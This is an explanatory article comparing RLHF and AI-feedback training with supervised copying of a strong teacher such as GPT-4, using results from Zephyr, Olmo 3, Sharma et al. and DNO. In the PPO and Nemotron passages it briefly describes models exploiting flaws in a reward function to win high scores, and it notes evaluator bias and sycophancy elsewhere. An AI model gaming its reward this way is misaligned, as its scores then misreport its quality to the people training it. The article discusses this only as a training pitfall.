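# Does RLHF improve a model, or does the model imitate GPT-4? Measuring gains against demonstrations from a strong teacher

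## Reinforcement learning from feedback and the models that supply its data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs that people prefer. It usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, called demonstrations. During RLHF, the model learns from judgements about which of several answers is better. People originally supplied both the demonstrations and the judgements, but since 2023 other language models have supplied much of this data. In the early years, these were mostly OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This makes a gain after RLHF hard to interpret. It may come from the feedback, or it may reflect the stronger model's quality, which SFT on that model's answers would have transferred for less money.

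*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team at the company Hugging Face built the chat model Zephyr-7B from Mistral 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. The team first trained Mistral 7B to copy about 200,000 dialogues from GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then took about 64,000 prompts for which GPT-4 had scored four answers, and trained the model to favour the top-scoring answer over one of the other three. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades replies from 1 to 10, the model scored 6.64 after copying the dialogues, 7.00 after one pass over the preferences and 7.34 after three. Llama 2 Chat 70B, a model ten times its size that Meta had trained on human feedback, scored 6.86.

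Training on GPT-4's preferences may have improved the model in a way that imitation would not have. But the gain may also have come from using a stronger teacher, since GPT-4 was a much better model than GPT-3.5 Turbo (8.99 against 7.94 on the same test) and nothing from GPT-4 had entered the fine-tuning before the preference stage. GPT-4 also scored the test, so part of the gain could be a shift towards the kind of answers GPT-4 rates highly.

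### From raw text to a trained assistant

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns from a vast body of text to give a higher probability to each next token (a word or part of a word), given the tokens before it. The pretrained model can continue almost any document but does not reliably do what a user asks. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, attribute this to the training objective, which is to predict the next token in a static document rather than to follow a user's intent.

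SFT keeps the same kind of objective and changes the text. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, write its loss, the quantity that training pushes down, as

$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is its demonstration, $D$ is the dataset, $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to $y$ given $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. Lowering the loss makes the demonstrations more probable. The formula has no term for quality, so it weights mediocre and excellent demonstrations equally, and the result depends heavily on who wrote them.

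Feedback training needs a different kind of data. For each prompt the developer collects two answers, typically from the model that has just been through SFT, and a person or another model picks the better one. Call the preferred answer $y_w$ and the other $y_l$. In classic RLHF these pairs train a reward model, which Wolfe, in *RLAIF*, describes as usually a copy of the language model, sometimes a smaller one, with an added component that outputs a score. Its loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical account of paired comparisons from 1952:

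$$L_{\mathrm{BT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\,\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

The function $r_\phi$ is the reward model, and the sigmoid $\sigma$ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If two answers have equal scores, the judge has a 50% chance of preferring either one; if one scores two points higher, the judge has about an 88% chance of preferring it. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices.

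The language model then trains to earn high scores without straying too far from where it began:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[r_\phi(x,y)\Big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is a frozen copy of its starting checkpoint. The KL divergence measures how far the model has moved from that copy. It is the average, over the model's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under $\pi_\theta$ to its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Srivastava and Aggarwal note that without some such constraint, a model can collapse into gibberish that exploits flaws in the reward function.

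In this objective, the answers $y$ come from the student, whereas in SFT they come from the teacher. The exact solution multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by $\exp(r_\phi/\beta)$ and rescales, so an answer that the starting model would almost never write stays rare unless its reward is very large.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm for this objective, repeats three steps. The model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update makes answers that scored higher than expected more probable and the others less probable. PPO limits how much each update can change the model. Many recent recipes use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which uses the average score of several answers to the same prompt as the expected score. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or code, developers often reward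 correct answers directly instead of using a reward model, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The KL penalty is also optional in practice. In *Olmo 3*, a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe dropping it from their reinforcement learning and seeing no loss of stability.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which dates from 2023 and which the Zephyr team used, needs neither a reward model nor the loop. Its inventors turned the exact solution around. If the best model is the starting model reweighted by reward, then the reward must equal $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the two, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. Putting the rest into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

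$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting checkpoint. It trains on a fixed file of pairs, and the answers can come from anywhere. Zephyr's came from other models, some of them far stronger than Mistral 7B. DPO on pairs written by other models can therefore carry over much of a strong model's writing, and it is closer to imitation than PPO is.

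### Teacher, critic and evaluator

Sharma and colleagues distinguish three jobs that a strong model can do. As a teacher it writes the demonstrations for SFT. As a critic it says which answer it prefers, or how good an answer is, during feedback training. As an evaluator it scores the finished model on prompts that were not in the training set. ("Critic" has an older meaning in reinforcement learning, a component inside algorithms such as PPO that predicts future reward. Here it always means the supplier of feedback.)

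One model often fills several of these roles. For Zephyr, GPT-3.5 Turbo was the teacher, while GPT-4 was both critic and evaluator. GPT-4 also wrote some of the answers it scored as critic. Sharma and colleagues used the same model and prompt wording for critic and evaluator to give feedback training its best chance. They still found that nearly all of feedback training's advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5 as teacher.

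People generally find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one, which is a large part of the case for collecting human preferences. Sharma and colleagues point out that for a language model, comparing answers can cost more than writing one, because the model has to read two full answers along with the prompt. Where that holds, a developer who pays for GPT-4's preferences needs a reason to think they will improve its model more than GPT-4's answers would.

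### How model-written data replaced human data

Human preference labels were expensive to collect, and Meta used over a million of them for Llama 2, according to Wolfe. Anthropic took the first step away from them in late 2022 with a method called Constitutional AI. A language model compared pairs of answers against 16 written principles and produced about 182,000 judgements of harmlessness. Anthropic mixed these with about 135,000 helpfulness comparisons that people still labelled. Researchers at Google went further in 2023 and used their PaLM 2 model to produce all the preference labels for a summarisation task. When people compared the resulting summaries with those of a model trained on human labels, they preferred each about half the time.

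Models also began to supply demonstrations, and this shift happened faster. Self-Instruct showed that a model could generate both instructions and answers for fine-tuning. In March 2023 Stanford's Alpaca applied the idea to Meta's LLaMA. Vicuna followed, trained on ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Sharma and colleagues note that the answers in Alpaca, ShareGPT and UltraChat (the source of Zephyr's dialogues) came from GPT-3.5 models.

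Preference data for open models arrived a few months later, after GPT-4 had become available. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2023) gathered 63,967 prompts and had four models answer each one, chosen at random from a pool of 17 that ranged from Alpaca 7B to GPT-4. GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. This yielded about 340,000 comparison pairs, nearly three times as many as the largest human-labelled set in the paper's survey of open data. Zephyr used UltraFeedback in October 2023, and the Allen Institute's Tülu 2 repeated the two-step design a month later. The timing left the standard open recipe with a mismatch between demonstrations from GPT-3.5 and preferences from GPT-4, which nobody seems to have planned.

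Post-training recipes have since grown longer. Tülu 3 (2024) and Olmo 3 both use SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. The survey *Large Language Models Post-training* (2025) treats DeepSeek-R1 as a landmark because its developers used large-scale reinforcement learning to produce long written reasoning, then distilled that reasoning into smaller models. Open reasoning models of this kind have largely replaced GPT-4 in these recipes, as Olmo 3 and NVIDIA's more recent *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) show.

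| Model | Main teachers | Source of preferences and rewards | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B (2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 scores | Tunstall and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 Think (2025) | QwQ-32B, DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3 32B answers paired with worse ones from Qwen3 0.6B; answer-checking programs; Qwen3 32B as judge of chat | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super (2026) | Kimi K3 (mathematics and science), DeepSeek V4 Pro (proofs), GLM-5.2 (competitive programming) | NVIDIA's own reward model for chat; DeepSeek-V4-Flash checking answers; code tests | *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* |

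The Olmo 3 recipe for preference pairs treats a 32-billion-parameter model's answer as better than a 0.6-billion-parameter model's, without any judge comparing the two. Olmo 3's non-reasoning version also uses pairs that a GPT model judged. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports 125,000 pairs of each kind for that version.

NVIDIA uses a newer type of critic, the generative reward model, which reasons in writing about two answers before scoring them. It chose this type because, according to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), such models generalise better than Bradley–Terry reward models, so the student has less room to win high scores by exploiting errors. The critic in that paper is Alibaba's Qwen3-235B after further training, partly on votes that people cast in a public chatbot comparison. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a critic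 built on the same Qwen model. Human judgement still reaches the student in these pipelines, but through another company's model.

Nemotron 3.5 Super's training is also hard to classify as either copying or feedback, because the model imitates teachers that were themselves trained on feedback. NVIDIA took one checkpoint, used reinforcement learning to train separate branches of it in different skills, and then used the branches as teachers for the original. In this last stage, called on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and is trained to move its probability for each token towards the specialist's.

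### Three different comparisons

Developers who report that feedback training "worked" may be comparing the model with its own starting checkpoint, with a model trained only by imitation, or with the teacher. These comparisons can give different answers, and an experiment from the development of Olmo 3 includes a version of all three. Ettinger and colleagues started with a 7B model that averaged 70.3 over ten benchmarks after SFT. DPO on the Qwen3 pairs raised that average to 72.9, while further SFT on the preferred answers alone, which came from Qwen3 32B, lowered it to 64.5. Qwen3 32B scored 83.2.

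Feedback training here beat the checkpoint it started from by 2.6 points. Most reports make this comparison, and it is the easiest one to do well on, since a second round of training on any good new data might also beat the starting checkpoint. Zephyr beat its starting checkpoint on MT-Bench. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares answers with those of an older OpenAI model, one pass of DPO raised the win rate only from 85.65% to 86.07%, well inside the margin of error.

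In the Olmo 3 experiment, DPO scored 8.4 points higher than fine-tuning on the same preferred answers, which is strong evidence that the contrast between good and bad answers carried information that the good answers alone did not. The result is narrow, though, because the checkpoint had already trained on demonstrations from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and the Olmo team suspects that the preferred answers, which came from Qwen3 32B, were worse than those. In a similar test by Tunstall and colleagues, a second round of SFT on the top-ranked UltraFeedback answers lowered Zephyr's score from 6.64 to 6.19. But with four models drawn from 17 for each prompt, GPT-4 would have been a candidate for only about a quarter of the prompts, so this was mostly not a test of copying GPT-4. A fair test needs a matched demonstration baseline, in which the same base model is fine-tuned on the same prompts, with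 answers from the strongest model anywhere in the feedback pipeline and equally careful tuning.

A student can gain from feedback what it could not gain by copying and still be far weaker than its teacher. The 7B model, for example, scored more than ten points below Qwen3 32B. Zephyr scored below GPT-3.5 Turbo on MT-Bench and about level with it on AlpacaEval (90.6% against 89.4%). Results are mixed for Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, a larger student with much longer reinforcement learning. Its teacher was Qwen3 32B, which wrote its preferred answers and judged its chat responses. Olmo scores higher than Qwen3 32B on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest (78.1 to 70.9) and on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions (68.1 to 37.3). It scores lower on LiveCodeBench, a programming test (83.3 to 90.2), and on the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic (80.1 to 88.3).

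## The experiment that replaced a weak teacher with GPT-4

In early 2024, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford University and the Toyota Research Institute ran the test that Zephyr's developers had not. They trained a range of base models with the usual mismatch, using demonstrations from GPT-3.5 and then preferences from GPT-4. They also trained the same base models on GPT-4's answers alone, with no feedback, and these did as well as the first group or better. When GPT-4 supplied both the demonstrations and the preferences, the preferences added little or nothing.

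The experiment provides good evidence that copying GPT-4 beats learning from its preferences, at least for the models and benchmark tested. The evidence that GPT-4's preferences add nothing to its demonstrations is weaker, mainly because of how the team built the preference pairs.

### How the experiment worked

All the training prompts came from ShareGPT conversations with a single question and answer. There were about 46,000 prompts, each with an answer from GPT-3.5. GPT-4 and an early version of Anthropic's Claude then answered the same prompts. The students were open base models of the time from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families.

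The main experiments used four recipes. A parallel set of runs put Claude in GPT-4's place.

| Recipe | Demonstrations | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | GPT-3.5, on all prompts | None |
| Weak teacher, strong critic | GPT-3.5, on 10% of prompts | GPT-4, on the other 90% |
| Strong teacher | GPT-4, on all prompts | None |
| Strong teacher and critic | GPT-4, on 10% of prompts | GPT-4, on the other 90% |

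Earlier work had found that feedback training needs some SFT first, so the feedback recipes had to use part of the prompts for demonstrations. The team chose 10% because Llama 7B improved quickly up to about that point and hardly at all with the rest of the data.

For each remaining prompt, the critic compared an answer from the teacher with one from the SFT-trained student. Most pipelines compare two answers from the student, but the team found that including the teacher's answer produced better models. The team then trained the student on these pairs with DPO.

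The test was AlpacaEval, which compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of text-davinci-003, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3. None of the instructions appeared in the training prompts. The critic in each run also evaluated the responses.

### Copying GPT-4 against learning from its preferences

When GPT-3.5 was the teacher, AI feedback worked about as well as Zephyr's results suggest it would. Preferences from GPT-4 or Claude raised win rates substantially, often by more than 10 percentage points over SFT on GPT-3.5's answers. But Llama 7B gained much less from GPT-4's preferences.

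But SFT on GPT-4's answers matched or beat that result for every base model, and the same was true of Claude. Mistral 7B won 71.1% of comparisons after training on GPT-4's preferences, a gain of 14.4 points over its score of about 57% after SFT on GPT-3.5's answers. SFT on GPT-4's answers instead gained about 20 points, so feedback delivered roughly 70% of the improvement that GPT-4's demonstrations did. Chance would not easily produce the remaining gap of five or six points, since each win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

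SFT matched or outperformed training on feedback, even though only the feedback trained students on the evaluator's own preferences. Sharma and colleagues therefore had reason to expect the opposite result. In a simple simulation, they traced it to the weakness of the initial student, which writes few good answers for the critic's feedback to reinforce.

When GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, the full pipeline scored about the same as SFT on GPT-4's answers alone, or slightly worse. The team tested Claude in both roles only on Llama 7B, where the feedback pipeline did worse than SFT on all of Claude's answers.

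The team hypothesized from this pattern that AI feedback helps when the critic is stronger than the teacher. They added a second condition, a sufficiently strong base model, because Llama 7B responded poorly to AI feedback. The paper's abstract attributes the gains from AI feedback "virtually entirely" to the gap between teacher and critic. The discussion is more careful, claiming only that replacing people with AI in the RLHF recipe may give worse results and cost more than it should.

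The experiment does not isolate the effect of the gap between teacher and critic, because GPT-3.5's students had both a weak teacher and a critic stronger than that teacher. The critic was always GPT-4 or Claude, so no run combined GPT-3.5 demonstrations with GPT-3.5 preferences. The hypothesis predicts that such a run would gain little. If it gained a lot, the explanation would have to be that weak demonstrations leave plenty of room for improvement and that even a weak critic can help.

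### Swapping preferences between Llama and Mistral

Llama 7B may have gained little because its answers were too poor to make informative preference pairs, or because the model couldn't make much use of preferences. To find out which, the team trained Llama 7B on the pairs built with Mistral 7B's answers, and Mistral 7B on the pairs built with Llama 7B's.

| Student | Win rate with Llama 7B's pairs | Win rate with Mistral 7B's pairs |
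|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Each student scored 2.6 points higher with Mistral's pairs, about one standard error of the difference. The two students' scores differed by more than 23 points whichever pairs they used. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a base model's internal representations limit how much it can learn from preferences, but they did not examine those representations.

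The swap changed only one answer in each pair, because the team's recipe took the other from GPT-3.5 in both datasets. The result suggests that Llama 7B's weakness lay mostly in the model. It is weaker evidence on whether a student benefits from comparisons among its own answers, because neither dataset contained any.

### The reinforcement learning runs

The February 2024 version of the paper tested only DPO, which left open whether online reinforcement learning would have done better. The NeurIPS version later that year added an experiment with PPO in an appendix. It took Mistral 7B after SFT on GPT-3.5's answers, trained a reward model on the same GPT-4 preferences that DPO had used, and ran PPO with five combinations of learning rate and KL penalty.

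Four of the five PPO runs improved on the SFT checkpoint, by 1.8 to 3.4 points, and the fifth lost 0.9 points. DPO had gained 14.4 points from the same preferences. The team takes the PPO results as support for its main finding, since even the best run scored far below SFT on GPT-4's answers.

That is true of these runs, but they are a poor guide to what PPO can do. To save computing power, the team used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The team suspects that its limited budget explains the gap between PPO and DPO. PPO produced less than a quarter of DPO's gain from the same data, so it was probably badly tuned.

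The reward model may also have been a problem. It agreed with GPT-4 on 84% of held-out pairs, but every pair contained one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from the student. If GPT-4 usually preferred GPT-3.5's answer, a reward model could score well by recognising which model had written each answer. That would be of little use during PPO, when the student writes all the answers.

### How the design choices affect the result

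In the main comparison, the team deliberately gave feedback an advantage by using the same model as critic and evaluator and by putting the teacher's answer in each pair. This makes it more impressive that SFT on GPT-4's answers kept up. However, an evaluator may also favour students that copy its own writing, which would help the SFT models.

When GPT-4 is both teacher and critic, each pair contains its own answer and one from a much weaker student, and it would presumably prefer its own most of the time. Training on such pairs mostly pushes the student towards GPT-4's answers, which SFT on those answers already does. This redundancy may explain the finding that feedback adds nothing when the teacher is strong. Testing whether GPT-4's judgement adds anything would require pairs whose ranking is less predictable, such as pairs of the student's own answers.

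The preference data was also fixed in advance. The student wrote its half of the pairs after SFT and wrote no new answers as it improved. This probably made training on feedback less effective. Some later work attributes much of the advantage of online training to on-policy data, meaning answers written by the current version of the student.

Tuning also favoured SFT. The team tried three learning rates for SFT, with three checkpoints each, and reported the best of the nine results. DPO started from the best SFT checkpoint but had one learning rate, one value of $\beta$ and three checkpoints. Picking the best of nine results gives a higher number than picking the best of three, even if the methods are equally good. This could account for some of the cases where SFT came out slightly ahead, though it is hard to say how much it mattered.

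The team limited the prompt and answer together to 512 tokens, or a few hundred words, and cut off anything longer. Truncation may have hurt SFT by teaching students to copy GPT-4 answers that stop in the middle. But copying tends to go wrong over long outputs, where a student's early mistakes lead it into situations that the demonstrations never covered. Short answers hide that weakness, so on balance the limit probably helped SFT.

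A single benchmark of general instructions is too narrow a test for the paper's conclusions. AlpacaEval rewards answers that an evaluator likes, and a student model can learn tone and layout by copying. The benchmark does not check whether a long calculation is right or a program runs. Its reference answers also came from an old model, so good students won most comparisons and their scores had less room to differ. A small gap on this test could be larger if the reference answers came from a stronger model.

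Even with these choices, the experiment gives good support for using GPT-4 demonstrations as a baseline. Anyone who trained on GPT-3.5 answers and GPT-4 preferences in 2023 could have done at least as well on AlpacaEval by training on GPT-4's answers instead. The experiment mostly leaves open whether better feedback could improve a model trained that way.

### Why the finding may not extend to human feedback

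Sharma and colleagues warn against concluding that SFT would also be enough when people supply the data. Earlier studies had repeatedly found that RLHF improves on SFT with human demonstrations. The team suggests this is because people who write answers at scale may have little incentive to write them well, or may not know enough about the subject. When they compare answers, though, they may prefer long and detailed ones, which can be better than what they would write themselves.

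This is the same hypothesis applied to people, that they make better critics than teachers. It is plausible, but the team collected no human data to test it. It also explains only why human preferences improve on human demonstrations. The paper doesn't test whether human preferences improve on demonstrations from a strong model, which is what a developer who can get such demonstrations needs to know.

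### Gains without a stronger critic

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), a review of training methods, still lists the finding among the significant criticisms of AI feedback. But other experiments have cast doubt on the hypothesis that the critic must be stronger than the teacher.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF*, an early paper by Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google, found that AI feedback improved on an SFT baseline even when the model supplying the preferences was no larger than the student. A model of that size would not have much better answers for the student to copy, so the gain is hard to attribute to a strong model's quality.

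Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, removed strong models from UltraFeedback by discarding every answer from a model about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better. Then they trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the remaining answers in two ways. SFT on the preferred answers lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, as one would expect from copying weaker models. DPO on the same answers, paired with worse ones, raised the average from 63.9 to 64.5.

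GPT-4 had ranked the pairs in that dataset, so a strong critic was still involved. To remove it, the team had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answer 50,000 prompts, then trained it with DPO to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B model from the same family. The average rose from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the preference reversed lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, but the reversed run makes it unlikely that just any DPO training would have produced it.

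The team's largest experiment started from the SFT checkpoint of the Allen Institute's Tülu 3 8B. In the original recipe, GPT-4o chose the best answers from a pool, including some from models with 70 billion parameters or more. These judgements cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead used Qwen 2.5 3B's answers as the preferred ones and Qwen 2.5 1.5B's as the rejected ones, without a judge. The resulting model matched Tülu 3 on average over 11 benchmarks.

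These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that feedback training needs a critic stronger than the teacher. The student can learn from the difference between two answers even when it could write better ones itself. But the results also support Sharma and colleagues' doubts about the value of using a strong critic. In the Tülu 3 setting, training on GPT-4o's choices among stronger answers helped no more, on average, than training on pairs of answers from two small models, with the larger model's answer marked as better.

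Geng and colleagues did not test SFT on answers from a model as strong as GPT-4o. Their SFT runs trained on text no better than the student's own, so they compared DPO with a weak baseline. The Olmo 3 comparison of DPO with SFT has the same limitation.

### GPT-4 Turbo as both teacher and critic

The closest thing to a direct counterexample is *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024), which appeared two months after the first version of Sharma and colleagues' paper. Rosset and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo as teacher and critic, and compared feedback training with SFT on GPT-4 Turbo's answers. Their student was a version of Mistral 7B already trained with SFT on another dataset.

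In practice, Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) is a form of DPO repeated over three rounds, with new prompts in each. In every round, the student writes five answers to each of about 20,000 prompts. GPT-4 Turbo also answers each prompt and scores all six answers on a six-point scale. Each training pair consists of a preferred answer that scored 5 or 6 and a rejected answer that scored clearly lower. The student trains on these pairs before the next round. Unlike in the earlier experiment, GPT-4 Turbo compares the student's answers with one another, and a student answer can beat GPT-4 Turbo's own.

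The test was AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for the evaluator's tendency to prefer longer answers.

| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 10.8% | 7.0% |
| SFT on GPT-4 Turbo's answers | 11.6% | 8.0% |
| DPO on a fixed set of pairs | 19.5% | 18.2% |
| Teacher's answer always preferred, no critic | 16.2% | 16.1% |
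| DNO, only pairs where the teacher's answer won | 21.6% | 19.2% |
| DNO, all pairs | 22.6% | 25.0% |

Feedback training scored 11 points higher than SFT on the length-controlled measure and 17 points higher on the raw one. The earlier experiment, which used GPT-4 in both roles, had the opposite result.

The SFT baseline looks suspiciously weak, however. Four epochs (passes over the data) of copying GPT-4 Turbo raised the length-controlled win rate by less than a point, while two further epochs on the student's original SFT data raised it by five points, to 15.9%. Rosset and colleagues set the learning rate for SFT to a tenth of the rate in most of their other runs, which may be why copying did so little. Still, 15.9% is well below every DNO result, so better tuning would have to improve the SFT baseline by a large amount to reverse the ranking.

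In two of the runs, the teacher's answer was always treated as the better one. Labelling GPT-4 Turbo's answer as better than the student's, with no critic, gained more than five points on the length-controlled measure. Having GPT-4 Turbo confirm that its answer was better brought the gain to nearly 11, almost as much as the full method. Most of the benefit on this measure therefore came from showing the student how its own answers differed from the teacher's. Including pairs in which a student's answer won added only one more point, although it added nearly six to the raw win rate.

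This feedback training depends heavily on the teacher's demonstrations. The result suggests that SFT is an inefficient way to use them, because it shows the student good answers but not what is wrong with its own. This conflicts with the result of Sharma and colleagues, who also trained on pairs of GPT-4 and student answers but saw little benefit. The two experiments differ in the student's earlier training, the number of rounds, the tuning and the opponent in the test, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered.

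### A later repetition on stronger students

In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) re-implemented the method with GPT-4o as teacher, critic and evaluator. They ran it in 2024 on two already post-trained models. The length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B Instruct. So the gains are not limited to one student model, though Mistral's answers also grew to more than five times their original length.

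In a separate set of Llama runs, the team removed GPT-4o's answers and kept only its scores of the student's own answers. The win rate fell from 43.9% to 37.0%, which was still 5.3 points above the starting model. By this measure, GPT-4o's preferences alone produced a little under half of the gain. The split is uncertain because the team ran each setting once and the raw win rate barely changed (41.8% against 40.9%). But the result suggests that a critic can improve a fairly strong student without supplying text to copy.

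The 8B student also improved with a weaker critic, keeping 62% of its length-controlled gain when Llama 3.1 70B Instruct replaced GPT-4o. The team could not tell whether the rest of the gain had come from GPT-4o's better judgement as critic or from its bias, as evaluator, toward answers like its own. They also did not record which model wrote the teacher's answers in that run.

Tsai and colleagues also tried two other on-policy methods, with only a brief search over learning rates, and both left Llama slightly worse than before training. The team draws no conclusions about those methods, and similar caution applies to the PPO runs by Sharma and colleagues.

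The study lacks a matched demonstration baseline. Its SFT runs used highly rated answers from UltraFeedback, many of them written by older models weaker than Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and reached only 33.7%. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run SFT on GPT-4o's answers. About half of their calls to GPT-4o had gone to generating an answer for each of the 63,967 prompts, so this baseline would have required no new training data.

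## Training on the teacher's answers as the baseline

A developer who pays a strong model to judge which of two answers is better could usually pay it to write answers instead, and train on those with SFT, the simplest step in the recipe. SFT on the strong model's answers is therefore the natural baseline. If a model trained on the feedback scores no higher, the extra cost and complexity produced no gain that the test can measure.

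Reinforcement learning researchers have long made this comparison. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relates SFT to behaviour cloning, in which a learner copies an expert's recorded actions and receives no reward. When recordings of a good expert exist, behaviour cloning is an easy method to try first.

### What feedback costs

Having a model judge two answers can cost more or less than having it write one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prompt has 200 tokens and each answer has 400, and that the provider charges five times as much for a token the model writes as for one it reads. Writing an answer then costs as much as reading 2,200 tokens, and a one-word verdict on two answers costs about as much as reading 1,000. But if the model writes 300 tokens of reasoning before its verdict, the cost of the verdict rises to about 2,500. Anyone who puts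 the teacher's answer in every preference pair, as Sharma and colleagues did, pays for both the answer and the verdict.

RLHF takes more work than training on the teacher's answers, mostly after the labels are collected. Before labeling, the student has to write answers for the critic to compare. Afterward, PPO needs a reward model and a value model alongside the student, and *RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025) notes that training often becomes unstable.

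Reinforcement learning is also harder to tune. Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, used it to teach four small models to operate software tools. A learning rate that worked for one model made two others much worse at multi-turn tasks, so the team had to choose a rate for each model.

### What has to match

A matched demonstration baseline uses the same base model, prompts and tuning effort as the pipeline, and trains on answers from the strongest model involved. That model may be the critic, or one that wrote some of the answers in the preference pairs. The prompts include those the pipeline reserves for preferences. Equal tuning means trying as many learning rates and checkpoints for SFT as for feedback training, and choosing among them on a validation set, not the test set.

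Each condition rules out another explanation for a gain. A better base model would have scored higher anyway, and extra prompts may cover topics in the test. The other two conditions address the weak teacher in Zephyr's recipe and the uneven tuning in the GPT-4 experiment.

### A worked example

The win rates below are invented. They come from an imaginary test of 805 prompts, the size of AlpacaEval.

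| Teacher | SFT only | SFT plus feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50 | 62 |
| Strong | 64 | 65 |

A developer who ran only the experiments in the top row would report a gain of 12 points (62 − 50). But the same model scores 2 points below the matched demonstration baseline (62 − 64). With the strong teacher held fixed, feedback adds 1 point (65 − 64).

Feedback improved the weak teacher's student by 12 points, while switching to the strong teacher without any feedback added 14. The preferences therefore delivered 12/14, or about 86%, of the gain from the strong model's answers. The 2-point shortfall suggests that the developer should have bought answers instead of preferences. For someone who already has the strong model's answers, the gain of 1 point is the relevant figure.

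These differences also need error bars. If a model's true win rate is $p$ and the test has $n$ prompts, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{805}} \approx 0.017$$

or about 1.7 points. For the difference between two independent win rates it is about 2.4 points. The headline gain is five times that, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The other two differences are each smaller than one standard error, and the developer could not tell whether feedback had beaten the matched baseline or lost to it. A gap of 2 points would reach two standard errors only with about 4,700 prompts. Comparing the models prompt by prompt lowers that number if they tend to win on the same prompts. None of this covers the variation from training the same model twice, which would widen the error bars further.

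### A real two-by-two, and a strong teacher with a weak student

*Learning to Learn from Context* (Wu, Xiao et al., 2026) fills in all four cells with current models. The student was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba with 35 billion parameters. It had to answer questions about long documents, in which the team had changed names and numbers so that a model could not rely on memory. Three teachers answered the same set of about 9,600 questions. After SFT on these answers, two of the resulting models went through reinforcement learning, in which a critic checked each answer against a list of requirements and the reward was the share of requirements met. The test was CL-bench, a set of 1,899 tasks in which an answer counts only if it meets every requirement.

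| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Student after SFT | Student after SFT and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 20.9 | 19.8 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 23.9 | 22.8 | 24.6 |
| Kimi-K3 | 27.0 | 19.7 | Not reported |

The student scored 13.7 before any of this training, and 16.9 after reinforcement learning without SFT.

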